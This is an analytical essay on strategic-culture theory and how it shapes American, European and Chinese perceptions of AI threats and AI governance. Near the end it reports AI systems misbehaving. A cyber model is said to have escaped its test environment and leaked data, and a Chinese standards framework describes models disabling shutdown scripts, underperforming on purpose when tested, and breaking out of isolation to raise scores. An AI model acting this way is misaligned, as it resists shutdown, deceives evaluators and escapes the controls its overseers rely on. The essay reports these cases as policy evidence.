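# How national strategic cultures shape AI threat perception and international AI agreements

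## What strategic culture means and why scholars dispute it

Strategic culture is the set of beliefs about conflict and the use of force that a group of decision makers takes for granted and uses to rank its strategic options. Scholars of international relations use the idea to ask why governments with similar weapons and rivals often prepare for different dangers. The same question now arises over artificial intelligence (AI), where governments disagree first about what the danger is and then about which rules would reduce it. The concept comes from the study of nuclear war, and specialists have argued for almost fifty years about what it covers and whether it explains anything.

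### The Soviet case

In the 1970s American planners worked on doctrines of limited nuclear war. If a war began, the United States would strike a few chosen targets, hold back the rest of its arsenal, and count on Moscow to recognise the restraint and respond with similar restraint. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Snyder (1977) doubted that Soviet leaders would interpret the signal as intended. Snyder argued that Soviet history, institutions and politics had produced a distinct way of thinking about strategy, and that limited-war doctrine clashed with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. Soviet leaders might therefore ignore American notions of which targets and weapons were off limits.

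Snyder attached three caveats: the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous; even deep beliefs could change slowly as technology and circumstances changed; and the temptations and constraints of a nuclear crisis might push leaders towards actions their doctrine did not favour. Much of the later dispute is already present in these caveats. Lock (2010) notes in *Refining Strategic Culture* that Snyder ended up treating culture as an explanation of last resort.

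*Strategic Culture*, a review for the US Joint Staff (Kuznar, Heath and Popp, 2023), reproduces Snyder's definition of the term as the ideas, trained emotional reactions and habits of behaviour that members of a country's strategic community learn from one another and share about nuclear strategy. This definition locates the culture in a community of specialists far smaller than the nation. It also includes behaviour, which a theory of strategic culture would presumably want to explain. Later scholars widened the concept further. Kuznar and colleagues reviewed 22 published definitions and found elements of five kinds: ideas, emotions, perceptions, experience and behaviour.

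### The central paradigm

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China, made the best-known attempt to narrow the concept. In *Caveat Emptor*, a talk to American defence analysts, Johnston (2023) reduces a strategic culture to its answers to three questions: how frequent conflict is in human affairs, how far disputes are zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and how well violence works. Johnston calls these answers the culture's central paradigm and places each on a scale from low to high. Someone at the low end of all three scales is a hyper-pacifist, and someone at the high end of all three is a hyper-militarist.

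Suppose a defence minister is at the top of every scale, and a neighbouring country has just moved two armoured divisions up to the border. She thinks war is normal, so she takes the deployment as preparation for war. She thinks the neighbour can gain only at her country's expense, so she sees nothing to bargain over. She also thinks force works, so striking early looks better to her than waiting. These beliefs lead her to rank a pre-emptive attack first, a fortified defence second and talks last.

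If the minister loses only her faith in force, she still expects war and sees no room for a deal, but she thinks an attack would lose more than it gained, so she ranks fortifications and allies first. If she instead keeps her faith in force but no longer believes that disputes are zero-sum, she thinks an agreement is worth having. She proposes that both sides pull back under inspection, but she keeps the army ready because she still thinks wars are common. A minister who differs from the hyper-militarist only in thinking war is rare will probably assume the divisions are on exercise and begin by asking about them, though she will fight hard if the answer is bad. A minister who is low on all three scales tries talks first and mobilises only as a last resort, because mobilising might start a war that neither side wanted.

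Each of these ministers would say that she was being realistic, not that she was following her culture. Johnston includes this effect in his definition, in which a strategic culture makes its ranking of options seem so factual that the preferred ones "seem uniquely realistic and efficacious". The case also suggests why the zero-sum scale matters so much for arms control, since a government at the top of the scale has no reason to sign an agreement except to gain time.

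To place real officials on the scales, an analyst needs evidence other than the policies those officials chose. Johnston looks for recurring metaphors, such as the Chinese claim to have "peace genes", and for historical analogies, such as Munich, Vietnam or China's "century of humiliation". He also looks for axioms that nobody argues for, such as "if you want peace, prepare for war", and notes which claims about cause and effect never come up, since their absence can show what a group finds unthinkable.

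In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Johnston applied a method of this kind to Ming dynasty China. He first checked whether the classic Chinese military texts agreed with one another about force. He then read the memorials in which Ming officials advised on policy towards the Mongols, to see whether their choices matched the texts. He found that Confucian language served mostly to legitimize policy, and that the underlying view was what he called a parabellum ("prepare for war") paradigm, which held that conflict is constant, stakes are close to zero-sum and offensive force is highly effective. This contradicted the usual view that Sun Zi's ideal of subduing an enemy without fighting expressed a Confucian preference for peaceful solutions.

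*Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026), from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, offers a different reading of the classics. It describes the culture as strategically defensive and tactically offensive, which is close to Beijing's description of its own policy of attacking only if attacked, and then being certain to retaliate. The two readings differ less than they seem to, since leaders who wait for an attack and then punish it also believe that force works. Still, placing a culture on the scales takes judgement, and careful readers of the same books can disagree.

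### Four generations of research

Johnston sorts the literature into four generations and criticises each, including his own. In the 1970s and 1980s, Snyder and Colin Gray, a co-founder of the American defence think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, attributed the difference between Soviet and American strategy to dominant beliefs unique to each country. Johnston objects that almost anything could count as culture in this work, so no observation could refute it, and that it easily led to stereotyping.

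Other writers of the 1980s, including Bradley Klein, were more suspicious of governments. They saw strategic culture as a set of widely available attitudes to violence that leaders use to make force against a supposed enemy look legitimate. Johnston objects that culture then only justifies choices leaders have made on other grounds and doesn't explain them. Lock thinks Johnston dismisses this view too quickly, because talk of enemies and of the need for force also helps to create the "we" that needs defending. Neither Gray nor Johnston says much about how people produce a strategic culture or pass it on.

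The third generation, in the 1990s, is Johnston's own. It defined culture narrowly, as taken-for-granted ideas about military force that produce a ranking of preferences. He now lists two problems with it: it concentrated on grand strategy, and it treated culture as an explanatory variable rather than as context. The second criticism reads like a partial concession to Gray, his main opponent. Since 2000, a fourth generation has brought in collective identity, smaller states, armed groups and the possibility of change. Johnston finds it too eclectic and still too attached to the nation as the unit of study, even though its members acknowledge subcultures. *Strategic culture as a (discursive) institution* (2020) is more hopeful about the fourth generation. It argues that the earlier generations could not explain changes in behaviour because they assumed that a culture was uniform across a nation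 and continuous over time, and that the fourth might drop both assumptions.

### Gray, Johnston and Poore

Scholars disagree most sharply over whether they can separate culture from behaviour. Johnston says that they must. Suppose an analyst infers from a country's many wars that it has a warlike culture, then cites that culture to explain the wars. No evidence could disprove this theory, because the analyst would have inferred a peaceful culture from a peaceful record. To avoid this circular reasoning, the analyst has to first identify the beliefs from speeches and texts, then check whether they predict choices better than rival explanations do. They may not, because a strategic culture can exist but have little effect when military routines, domestic opposition, a leader's personality or an adversary's moves interfere.

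Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, replied that separating culture from behaviour repeats the error of a doctor who treats body and mind as entirely separable. Officials, soldiers and institutions have all absorbed a culture before they act, so every strategic act is partly cultural. Gray uses "context" to mean both what surrounds behaviour and, from the Latin root, what weaves it together, and he prefers the second sense. "Germans cannot help but be Germans", he writes, even when they have to wage a kind of war they would not have chosen. This rules out any explanation of behaviour outside culture, which Gray accepts as a "methodologically appalling truth". On his view, a scholar should ask what an action means to the people who take it, which is a more modest aim than predicting the action.

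Gray's main example is Britain in the First World War. British strategists thought in terms of sea power, yet from 1914 to 1918 Britain raised an enormous army and fought on land. Gray says that culture explains why this role felt so strange to the British, but not why Britain took it on.

Johnston took this as an unintended concession, because if the British acted against their strategic culture, something else explains the act, and a scholar can then test the two influences against each other. Still, the two men disagree less than their tone suggests. Gray admits that some early work, including his own, was "perilously tautological", that one community may hold several strategic cultures, and that it might be better to reserve "culture" for ideas and call patterned behaviour "style". Johnston (1999), in *Strategic cultures revisited*, answers that they agree on a great deal, above all that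 strategic cultures are more than by-products of the distribution of military power.

Poore (2003), in *What is the context?*, finds both Gray's and Johnston's positions unstable. Gray says that culture is everywhere, but treats geography and other material conditions as if they influenced states from outside it. Poore's remedy is "context all the way down", the view that a mountain range or a missile has no strategic meaning until people interpret it through their culture. Against Johnston, Poore questions how anyone could measure strategic culture. Johnston accuses Gray of reducing nations to fixed essences, but to test whether a parabellum culture or its peaceable rival (which Johnston calls "Mencian", after the Confucian philosopher Mencius) drove a decision, he must define the essence of each. He also lacks a rule for telling when officials have absorbed a culture or why a new one takes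 over. Poore recommends describing single cases in detail and giving up on causal tests.

Poore grants that following that advice makes a tautology inevitable, and a tautology cannot show whether two governments would have feared the same things had they held the same beliefs. Anyone who says that officials fear a technology because of their strategic culture is making a causal claim, and needs to explain what those officials would have feared without it. Johnston has the stronger argument on this point. Before making such a claim, though, analysts still need Gray's kind of interpretation to work out what a phrase or a troop movement means to the people involved. Johnston's own reading of the Ming texts is this kind of interpretation.

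Kuznar and colleagues offer a compromise. They include behaviour in the definition only if it is traditional and repeated, such as a habit of attacking in mass formations that military academies still teach, and leave all other behaviour for the theory to predict. This doesn't settle how often an action must recur before it counts as a tradition. Gray (2006), in *Out of the Wilderness*, was impatient with the whole question and thought it mattered only to theorists.

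Specialists agree more about the limits of the concept. Kuznar and colleagues report that about two dozen of them, at a workshop the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded in 2005, agreed that strategic culture changes slowly, that it is one influence among several, and that military strength or alliances may override it. Jeannie Johnson (2006), in *Strategic Culture*, an essay that grew out of the same project, distinguishes strategic culture from a new administration's plans, which have to work through that culture, though determined leaders can sometimes push through a policy that conflicts with it. Kuznar and colleagues treat whether strategic culture influences behaviour at all as an open question to test case by case. Some scholars would drop the concept, and realists, who explain policy by relative power, doubt that it adds much.

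### Two ways to misread a rival

The practical argument for studying strategic culture is that it helps analysts avoid mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as we do. The American planners Snyder described made this mistake when they expected Moscow to follow their rules. Gray saw it in some American analysts during the Cold War, who were confident that they had found universal laws of nuclear stability, a belief he considered thoroughly American.

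The opposite error is to assume that the rival thinks entirely differently. Johnston calls this "maximum difference imaging" and thinks US-China relations are especially prone to it. Americans credit the Chinese with a gift for deception and very long-term planning, and cite the board game Go as evidence, as Henry Kissinger did. Chinese commentators describe Americans as bent on hegemony and themselves as peaceful by nature. In the early 1980s, similarly sweeping claims that the Soviets favored pre-emptive attack helped justify American plans for fighting a nuclear war.

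Gray thinks a little stereotyping is unavoidable and that some of it is accurate. British soldiers in the Second World War correctly expected the German army to be tactically flexible, because they or their fathers had long and painful experience of fighting it. Many Americans expected it to be rigid and learned in Tunisia that they were wrong. An analyst who derives a picture of a rival from a board game has no such experience to check it against. Studying strategic culture helps analysts avoid mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as they do, but done badly it encourages the opposite assumption, that a rival must think differently. Johnston therefore wants analysts to allow that a rival's dominant culture may resemble their own.

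Johnston also wants analysts to stop speaking of "Chinese strategic culture" in the singular. He finds elements of three strategic cultures in China. One is hyper-militarist and draws on Maoist ideas of struggle, Leninist fear of ideological contamination and ethnic stereotypes. Another is ordinary power politics, in which national interests collide but partly overlap, and officials use both force and institutions to defend sovereignty. The third is liberal and internationalist, and holds that development benefits everyone and that trade and multilateral bodies can keep conflict within bounds. Johnston would have analysts say instead that decision makers in Beijing currently hold a certain type of strategic culture. This claim is easier to check because it specifies who holds the beliefs and allows that other people may replace them. It also makes it harder to test culture against politics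 as an explanation, because a change of leaders can change the dominant strategic culture even if nobody's beliefs change.

Beliefs of this kind could affect international rules through threat perception and norms. Threat perception is a government's judgement of what could harm it, how badly, how probably and through whom. In Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996), Ronald Jepperson, Alexander Wendt and Peter Katzenstein give the example of Canada and Cuba, which are roughly comparable in material power relative to the United States, although Washington treats Canada as an ally and Cuba as a threat. They attribute the difference to ideas, but expect realists to trace it back to the distribution of power. Securitisation, the process by which an issue comes to justify exceptional measures, starts from such judgements. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave,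 whether or not it is written into law. Johnson notes that norms can lead governments to reject efficient weapons as unacceptable, as with nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Norms also change as they spread between countries, most deliberately through localisation, in which local actors rework a foreign norm to fit their existing beliefs.

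## How strategic culture shapes what a state fears from AI

Officials have to judge a new AI capability with little evidence of how much harm it will do, so the beliefs they already hold can influence their judgement. Strategic culture could affect this judgement in two stages. Officials first compare the capability with cases they remember, and infer from them what is in danger and who endangers it. An institution then takes charge, perhaps a defence ministry or a market regulator, and its staff look for the dangers within its remit and overlook others.

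Suppose a company announces a model that finds software flaws faster than any human team. An official who thinks conflict is constant and zero-sum may remember the atomic bomb and ask which rival will have such a model next. The defence ministry takes charge of the issue, and its analysts start counting foreign data centres. A colleague who is reminded of a drug with dangerous side effects asks whether the company tested the model properly. If that colleague wins the argument, a regulator takes charge instead, and its staff read test reports. A year later, whichever institution took charge will have plenty of evidence of the danger it was looking for.

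Factors other than culture can explain any step in this process. A government whose own companies built a new model may be calmer or more alarmed than others because it knows more about the model. Officials may recall a particular past case because of recent news or one persuasive adviser, rather than because of beliefs the whole group shares. They may name a rival as the source of danger because the rival is preparing to use the technology against them, or because a foreign threat wins a bigger budget. The law may determine which institution takes charge. The EU has little authority over its members' defence, so its AI legislation would concern markets and rights even if every European official feared war. And a bad enough accident can make an institution notice a danger outside its remit.

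### Precision weapons in three armed forces

Precision weapons, an older military technology, provide some historical evidence. In the 1970s, microprocessors, lasers and better sensors allowed armed forces to hit targets far behind the front with conventional weapons. *The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel understood these weapons. Their armed forces knew the same technology but reached different conclusions about it. The Soviets had the theory first, the Americans had the weapons first, and the Israelis were the first to use the weapons in battle but the last to develop a theory.

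Soviet military theorists thought of modern war as a series of revolutions. Adamsky recounts in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* that they had already identified two, one that began with mechanised warfare and another with nuclear weapons and missiles. In the mid-1970s they compared the new electronics with those two and announced a third. Under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, they revived a 1930s theory of striking an enemy through the whole depth of its forces. They also worked out the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which links sensors, a command system and long-range weapons so that forces can hit a target before it moves. They expected these conventional strikes to be nearly as effective as tactical nuclear weapons. When they studied American weapons trials in the late 1970s, they credited the US military with a more advanced concept than it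 had.

The Soviet Union never fully put the theory into practice, which shows that officials can believe in a danger and still fail to turn that belief into policy. Ogarkov quarrelled with the defence minister and lost his post in 1984, and the economy could not supply the weapons.

The American military had the opposite problem. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined its work on precision strike in a project called Assault Breaker, and most officers saw the results as a better way to stop Soviet tanks. Adamsky's chapter on the United States, *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, rules out ignorance of Soviet thinking as the reason, since the CIA had circulated a translation of a major Soviet work on the subject in 1974. Yet a US intelligence forecast for the 1980s concluded that the new technologies, even in combination, would not revolutionise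 war in the foreseeable future. Mainstream opinion changed only after the 1991 Gulf War, when Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon unit of about a dozen experts, reported that the Soviets had been right.

Israel's air force used the technology in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982. According to *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs*, another of Adamsky's chapters, it destroyed 19 Syrian missile batteries in two hours, then shot down more than 20 aircraft without losing any of its own. Israeli commanders credited good equipment and clever improvisation, and did not change their doctrine. Starting in the mid-1990s, a military research institute developed a theory from Soviet and American ideas, and the army adopted a version of it in 2006.

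Adamsky attributes these differences to styles of thought. He describes the Soviet style as holistic, meaning that people consider the whole situation and expect it to change. The American style is analytical, meaning that people isolate an object from its setting and ask how to use it. Americans also had great faith in technology and tended to judge foreigners by American standards, so many US experts dismissed Soviet articles about a coming revolution as futuristic nonsense. Israeli officers were practical, informal and wary of theory. According to a review on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, only 74 of the 3,057 articles in the Israeli army's journal between 1948 and 2000 dealt with theory.

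Simpler explanations could account for much of this. The Soviets were the intended target of the American weapons, so they had good reason to think hard about them, although Adamsky notes that part of the Soviet debate began before the new Western doctrines appeared. The Soviet General Staff and military academies had thousands of people studying future war, while the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had no body that looked across all the services. Adamsky traces this gap to America's decentralised culture, but the organisational explanation could hold without the psychological one. The historian Azar Gat objects that American and NATO doctrines for using the weapons date from the same years as the Soviet theory. Adamsky finds this persuasive, but answers that Americans still saw the weapons only as a way to make existing forces more effective.

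Marshall's office is the hardest case for Adamsky to explain. Its analysts were Americans who reasoned much as the Soviets did, and he calls them the exception that proved the rule. They could equally show that a few people with an unusual job can reason outside their national style. Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, questioned whether the framework could have predicted which country would adopt the theory or could only explain the outcome afterwards. The comparison shows that the same hardware can look like an ordinary improvement to one military and a revolution to another, and it suggests that the memory of earlier revolutions prepared Soviet officers to see a new one. It is weaker evidence that a national way of thinking caused this difference.

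### Culture at three levels

Marshall's office is easier to explain if a state can contain several cultures. Farrell and Payne argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture* that culture shapes military AI at organisational, national and international levels, producing similarities between states as well as differences. They see early signs that the United States, Russia and China develop and use military AI differently.

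Payne makes a related case in *The British way in AI warfare* (2021), an essay for the defence website Wavell Room. He rejects technological determinism, the idea that a technology arrives fully formed and changes society on its own. He notes that the rival armies of the 1930s all had tanks but used them in very different ways. He expects British military AI to reflect both British ethics and the armed forces' habits, such as mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and let juniors decide how to achieve it.

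At the organisational level, military services of the same country can disagree about a technology. Adamsky notes that the US air force and navy have traditionally relied on technology more than the army and marines have, so they might trust AI sooner. At the international level, Farrell and Payne suggest that groups of states and scientific communities may come to share a view of what is appropriate and effective in military AI. Something similar happened with precision weapons, when Marshall's office learned from Soviet writings and, from 1997, met regularly with the Israeli institute. Since ideas about warfare passed between Cold War enemies, AI researchers who read one another's papers may also come to share fears that their governments don't share.

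The three levels also make the argument hard to refute, because a scholar can attribute any difference between two militaries to national culture and any similarity to international culture. To test the argument, the scholar would have to say beforehand which level should matter in a given case and what evidence would count against it.

### Securitisation and the thing in danger

Officials who have decided that a technology is dangerous still have to persuade other people that it justifies exceptional measures. The Copenhagen School, the scholars who developed the theory of securitisation, holds that an issue becomes a security matter only when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable and an audience accepts this. The valuable thing, called the referent object, may be the state, social order, individual rights or humanity, and the choice affects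 the remedy. A minister who tells parliament that AI endangers the state will probably ask for secrecy and export controls, but one who says it endangers individual rights will probably ask for inspections and access to the courts.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that whether a warning about AI persuades people depends partly on the audience. People who work with an AI system every day are harder to convince because they can compare an abstract warning with their own experience. If a government moves advanced AI into classified programmes, few people have that experience, so warnings meet less resistance. A defence ministry that takes charge of AI because of fears about the technology could therefore strengthen those fears.

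People also use the language of security for reasons other than fear. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" were weaponising AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in AI companies' advice to the US government on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, argued that open markets and policies favouring technological dynamism best serve national security. Companies have a reason to make such arguments even if their managers don't worry about China, because they gain from light regulation.

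Arias's research on climate change at the United Nations, which *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) summarises, supports the same conclusion. The five permanent members of the Security Council are more likely than other states to call climate change a security threat, which moves the issue towards a body they dominate. Small island states may resist the label because they would lose control of the agenda. An analyst who measured fear by counting security language might therefore wrongly conclude that France fears rising seas more than Tuvalu does.

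### The vocabulary of AI policy in the US, the EU and China

Securitisation theory explains less about what happens once an institution has taken charge. Guo and Zhang (2026) address this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* by mapping the vocabulary of official AI documents from the United States, the EU and China between 2023 and 2025. These include laws such as the EU's AI Act, executive instruments such as President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and strategic documents such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They expected the words around "safety" to reflect a legal and bureaucratic approach in the EU, a market-liberal one in the United States, and one in China that treats development, security and political order as inseparable.

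Guo and Zhang moved a window of 15 words along the texts and recorded which terms fell inside it together. Common words often meet by accident, so they scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they only ever appear together. For example, the published counts for the American documents imply about 2,000 windows, of which 280 contain "safety" and 15 contain "robustness". The two words would appear together in about two windows by chance, but they do so in 14, which gives a score of 0.383.

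Guo and Zhang then joined the associated terms into a network for each jurisdiction, with a special rule that preserved frequent links to key words such as "safety". They measured each term's importance in two ways. Degree centrality is the share of other terms that the term is linked to, and they take it to show what a government sees as the problem. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms, and they take it to show where officials exercise control.

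| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generation/synthesis of content (0.484) |
| Closest to "safety" by NPMI | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |

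Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability". All three governments speak of safety, but they pursue it through different procedures aimed at different things. On this view, the three do not govern the same thing, and technical adjustments alone cannot align their rules.

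Some of the figures are weak evidence. A 15-word window that advances one word at a time covers each word 15 times, so the 15 windows with "robustness" probably come from a single use, right beside "safety". "Reliability" has the same count. The finding that American documents treat safety as engineering performance may therefore be based on one sentence. "Finance" scores 0.401 on eigenvector centrality in the American network although it occurs only six times, probably because officials list it alongside education and employment. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, with 715 shared windows. Guo and Zhang call *anquan* a "super-node", but its degree centrality shows that it is linked to 14 of the 49 other terms in the Chinese network, the same number as "safety" in the European and American networks.

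Guo and Zhang's claim that states lack a common object also goes further than the evidence. They think it undermines the realist view that states are competing over a single asset, yet Washington restricts exports of Nvidia's AI chips because China wants them too. Governments can regulate a technology differently and still compete for it. The study better supports the narrower claim that regulators will struggle to accept one another's safety certificates. For example, a European inspector would learn little about a chatbot's effect on health from a Chinese test of whether its answers disturb public order.

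Word networks can show which procedures a government has attached to a word, and so what its officials are likely to check, but they are much weaker evidence of what the government believes. Lawyers write a statute to fit the legal powers available. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes military uses, so it isn't evidence of whether Europeans fear a war. Chinese writers use a single word for both safety and security, whatever they believe. Governments also keep some fears secret, and a new leader can discard the documents, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. Guo and Zhang themselves warn that policy texts set out an ideal and that practice may differ.

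They also attribute their networks to institutional habits rather than to beliefs about conflict and force. Their evidence is therefore about how institutions handle a threat after officials have recognised it. To test beliefs about AI as Johnston tested those of Ming officials, a scholar would need minutes, memoirs or interviews showing which past cases officials mentioned when a new model appeared, and what they recommended.

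### One cyber model, four threats

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in the media library FFmpeg. It also escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared a limited version with companies such as Google and Microsoft for defensive work. Officials could describe these facts in at least four ways.

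The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reported in August 2026 that some Chinese officials thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons, and that they questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. On this view, the United States endangers the Chinese state, and the natural response is to build an equivalent model, strengthen networks and prepare sanctions against American AI companies. Joint safety testing looks unwise because it might reveal weaknesses to the enemy.

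A market regulator might treat the same model as a product hazard. Its concern would be that a careless manufacturer could harm people, such as patients in a hospital whose computers fail. The regulator would require tests and documentation before sale, accident reports afterwards, and compensation for victims. The manufacturer's nationality would hardly matter. Such rules do less to control a model that a company keeps for its own use.

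Officials whose first concern is social order would ask who could use an AI model to cause unrest. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, listed six AI risks and began with political, institutional and ideological security. His examples of that risk were fabricated rumours and incitement. Someone with the same priorities could also worry that a cyber model would help dissidents publish state secrets, or help criminals shut down payment systems and start a panic. These worries would be a reason to control who uses the model, through registration of providers, identity checks and limits on foreign services.

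The escape from the test environment suggests a loss-of-control risk, in which the danger comes from the system itself and a rival's citizens are as exposed as one's own. Governments would want stronger containment, a reliable way to interrupt a model, and perhaps a pause in training until tests improve. They would also have a reason to warn one another about accidents, even if they trusted each other on nothing else.

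One government can hold several of these views at once. Chen also named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure, but did not allege that anyone had used them against it. Chen's article appeared in the journal of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters, notes that this regulator has warned since September 2024 that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power on its own. The intelligence ministry emphasises hostile foreigners, while the regulator also plans for systems that escape human control, even though the two agencies presumably share much the same national culture. Anyone who attributes China's fears to its strategic culture therefore has to explain why its leaders listen to one agency more than the other.

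## What the United States and China fear from AI

Since 2025, American and Chinese officials have mostly mentioned five dangers from AI: losing to the other country, attacks by terrorists or criminals, loss of human control over AI systems, accidental escalation between armed forces, and disorder at home. President Trump puts losing to China far above the rest. China has no single ranking, because its ministries and leaders emphasise different dangers.

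### What scholars say the two countries believe

American strategic culture is usually described as offensive and Chinese strategic culture as defensive. According to *Comparative Analysis of U.S. and Chinese Strategic Cultures*, two oceans and weak neighbours gave Americans long periods of peace. Americans came to see force as a proper way to spread democracy and to remove threats before they fully appear, as in Iraq. The Chinese remember invasion and humiliation by great powers, so their leaders treat sovereignty as absolute, avoid alliances and oppose any dominant power, a principle they call anti-hegemonism. Adamsky, writing on precision weapons, adds that Americans also have a strong faith in technology.

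Scholars disagree about whether China's strategic culture is defensive, although the article claims they agree. Johnston found that Ming officials held beliefs nearly opposite to those of a defensive culture. Much of the article's evidence is behaviour, such as its count of 251 American military interventions since 1991 and no Chinese ones since 1990. Using such evidence risks the circular reasoning that Johnston warned against, in which culture is inferred from behaviour and then used to explain it. AI policy is a fairer test because nobody derived the two cultures from it.

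If the contrast holds, Chinese leaders should worry that foreigners will use AI to undermine the Communist Party or keep China dependent. American leaders should worry about a rival catching up, and should expect better technology to solve the problems that technology creates. The belief in acting early is little help in predicting policy unless one knows which dangers officials have recognised. Washington has acted early against China by restricting exports of advanced chips. The same belief might also lead it to restrain AI itself, which its own builders say could kill everyone, but it has left the American companies that issue these warnings largely free to continue.

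### Trump's fear of losing the lead

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI companies should slow down until safety measures caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump responded the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation, but said he worried about losing the American lead to China and that winning would help to address the risks. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said these forces were describing things that would not happen, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

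Trump went further at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes him comparing people who fear that AI will kill us with those who had predicted death from global warming. He promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the only oversight he offered was that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. By 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, his tone had changed a little. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. He did not say what those elements were and still opposed any "globalist regulation".

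The administration's strategy documents have much the same priorities. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, lists the documents in an essay collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, together with orders to speed up data centre construction, promote exports and prevent "woke AI". In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, which brings the most advanced models into government science. Lu describes the American approach as a bet that a few large companies will use their technical lead to set the world's standards.

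Officials below the president take other dangers more seriously than his speeches suggest. The Action Plan also calls for government tests of whether advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological and chemical weapons, and for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. These measures mainly target terrorists and criminals. The order against "woke AI" is the nearest American equivalent to China's concern with ideology, but it covers only models federal agencies buy.

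The Pentagon has rules meant to prevent accidental escalation. Its Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons both before development and before fielding. An American declaration on military AI also calls for safeguards against unintended escalation. Both texts predate Trump's second term.

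Trump's speech to the UN in September 2025 fits the American faith in technology, because he presented AI as part of the remedy even for weapons that could kill millions. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he announced an effort to end the development of biological and nuclear weapons by using AI for verification, though he offered few details.

Speeches are easy to make, so a government's sacrifices are a better guide to its fears. American companies lose sales when Washington restricts chip exports. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department added limits on remote access to certain advanced chips. Washington has made no comparable sacrifice to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

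### China's competing lists

The fullest list from a Chinese official is the one that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published on 13 September 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, gives all six of his risks:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten the political system.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
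3. Foreign spies can gather secrets on a larger scale, and Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries use export controls, technical standards and closed models to hold others back.
5. AI disrupts the way the state governs society.
6. AI changes the nature of war. Chen cited the American and Israeli conflict with Iran, in which he said AI had moved from a supporting part to a key one.

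Foreigners are the main culprits under most of the six headings, none of which is loss of human control. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports the view of Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, that Beijing treats AI safety as a confrontation with adversaries and will not trade political security for an international agreement.

Gao's reading fits the intelligence ministry better than the rest of the government. On 14 September, the day after Chen's article, TC260, a national standards committee under the internet regulator, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may become unable to predict or control its pace and direction. The committee describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when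 they noticed they were being tested, and others that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. It wants AI to remain under human control at all times.

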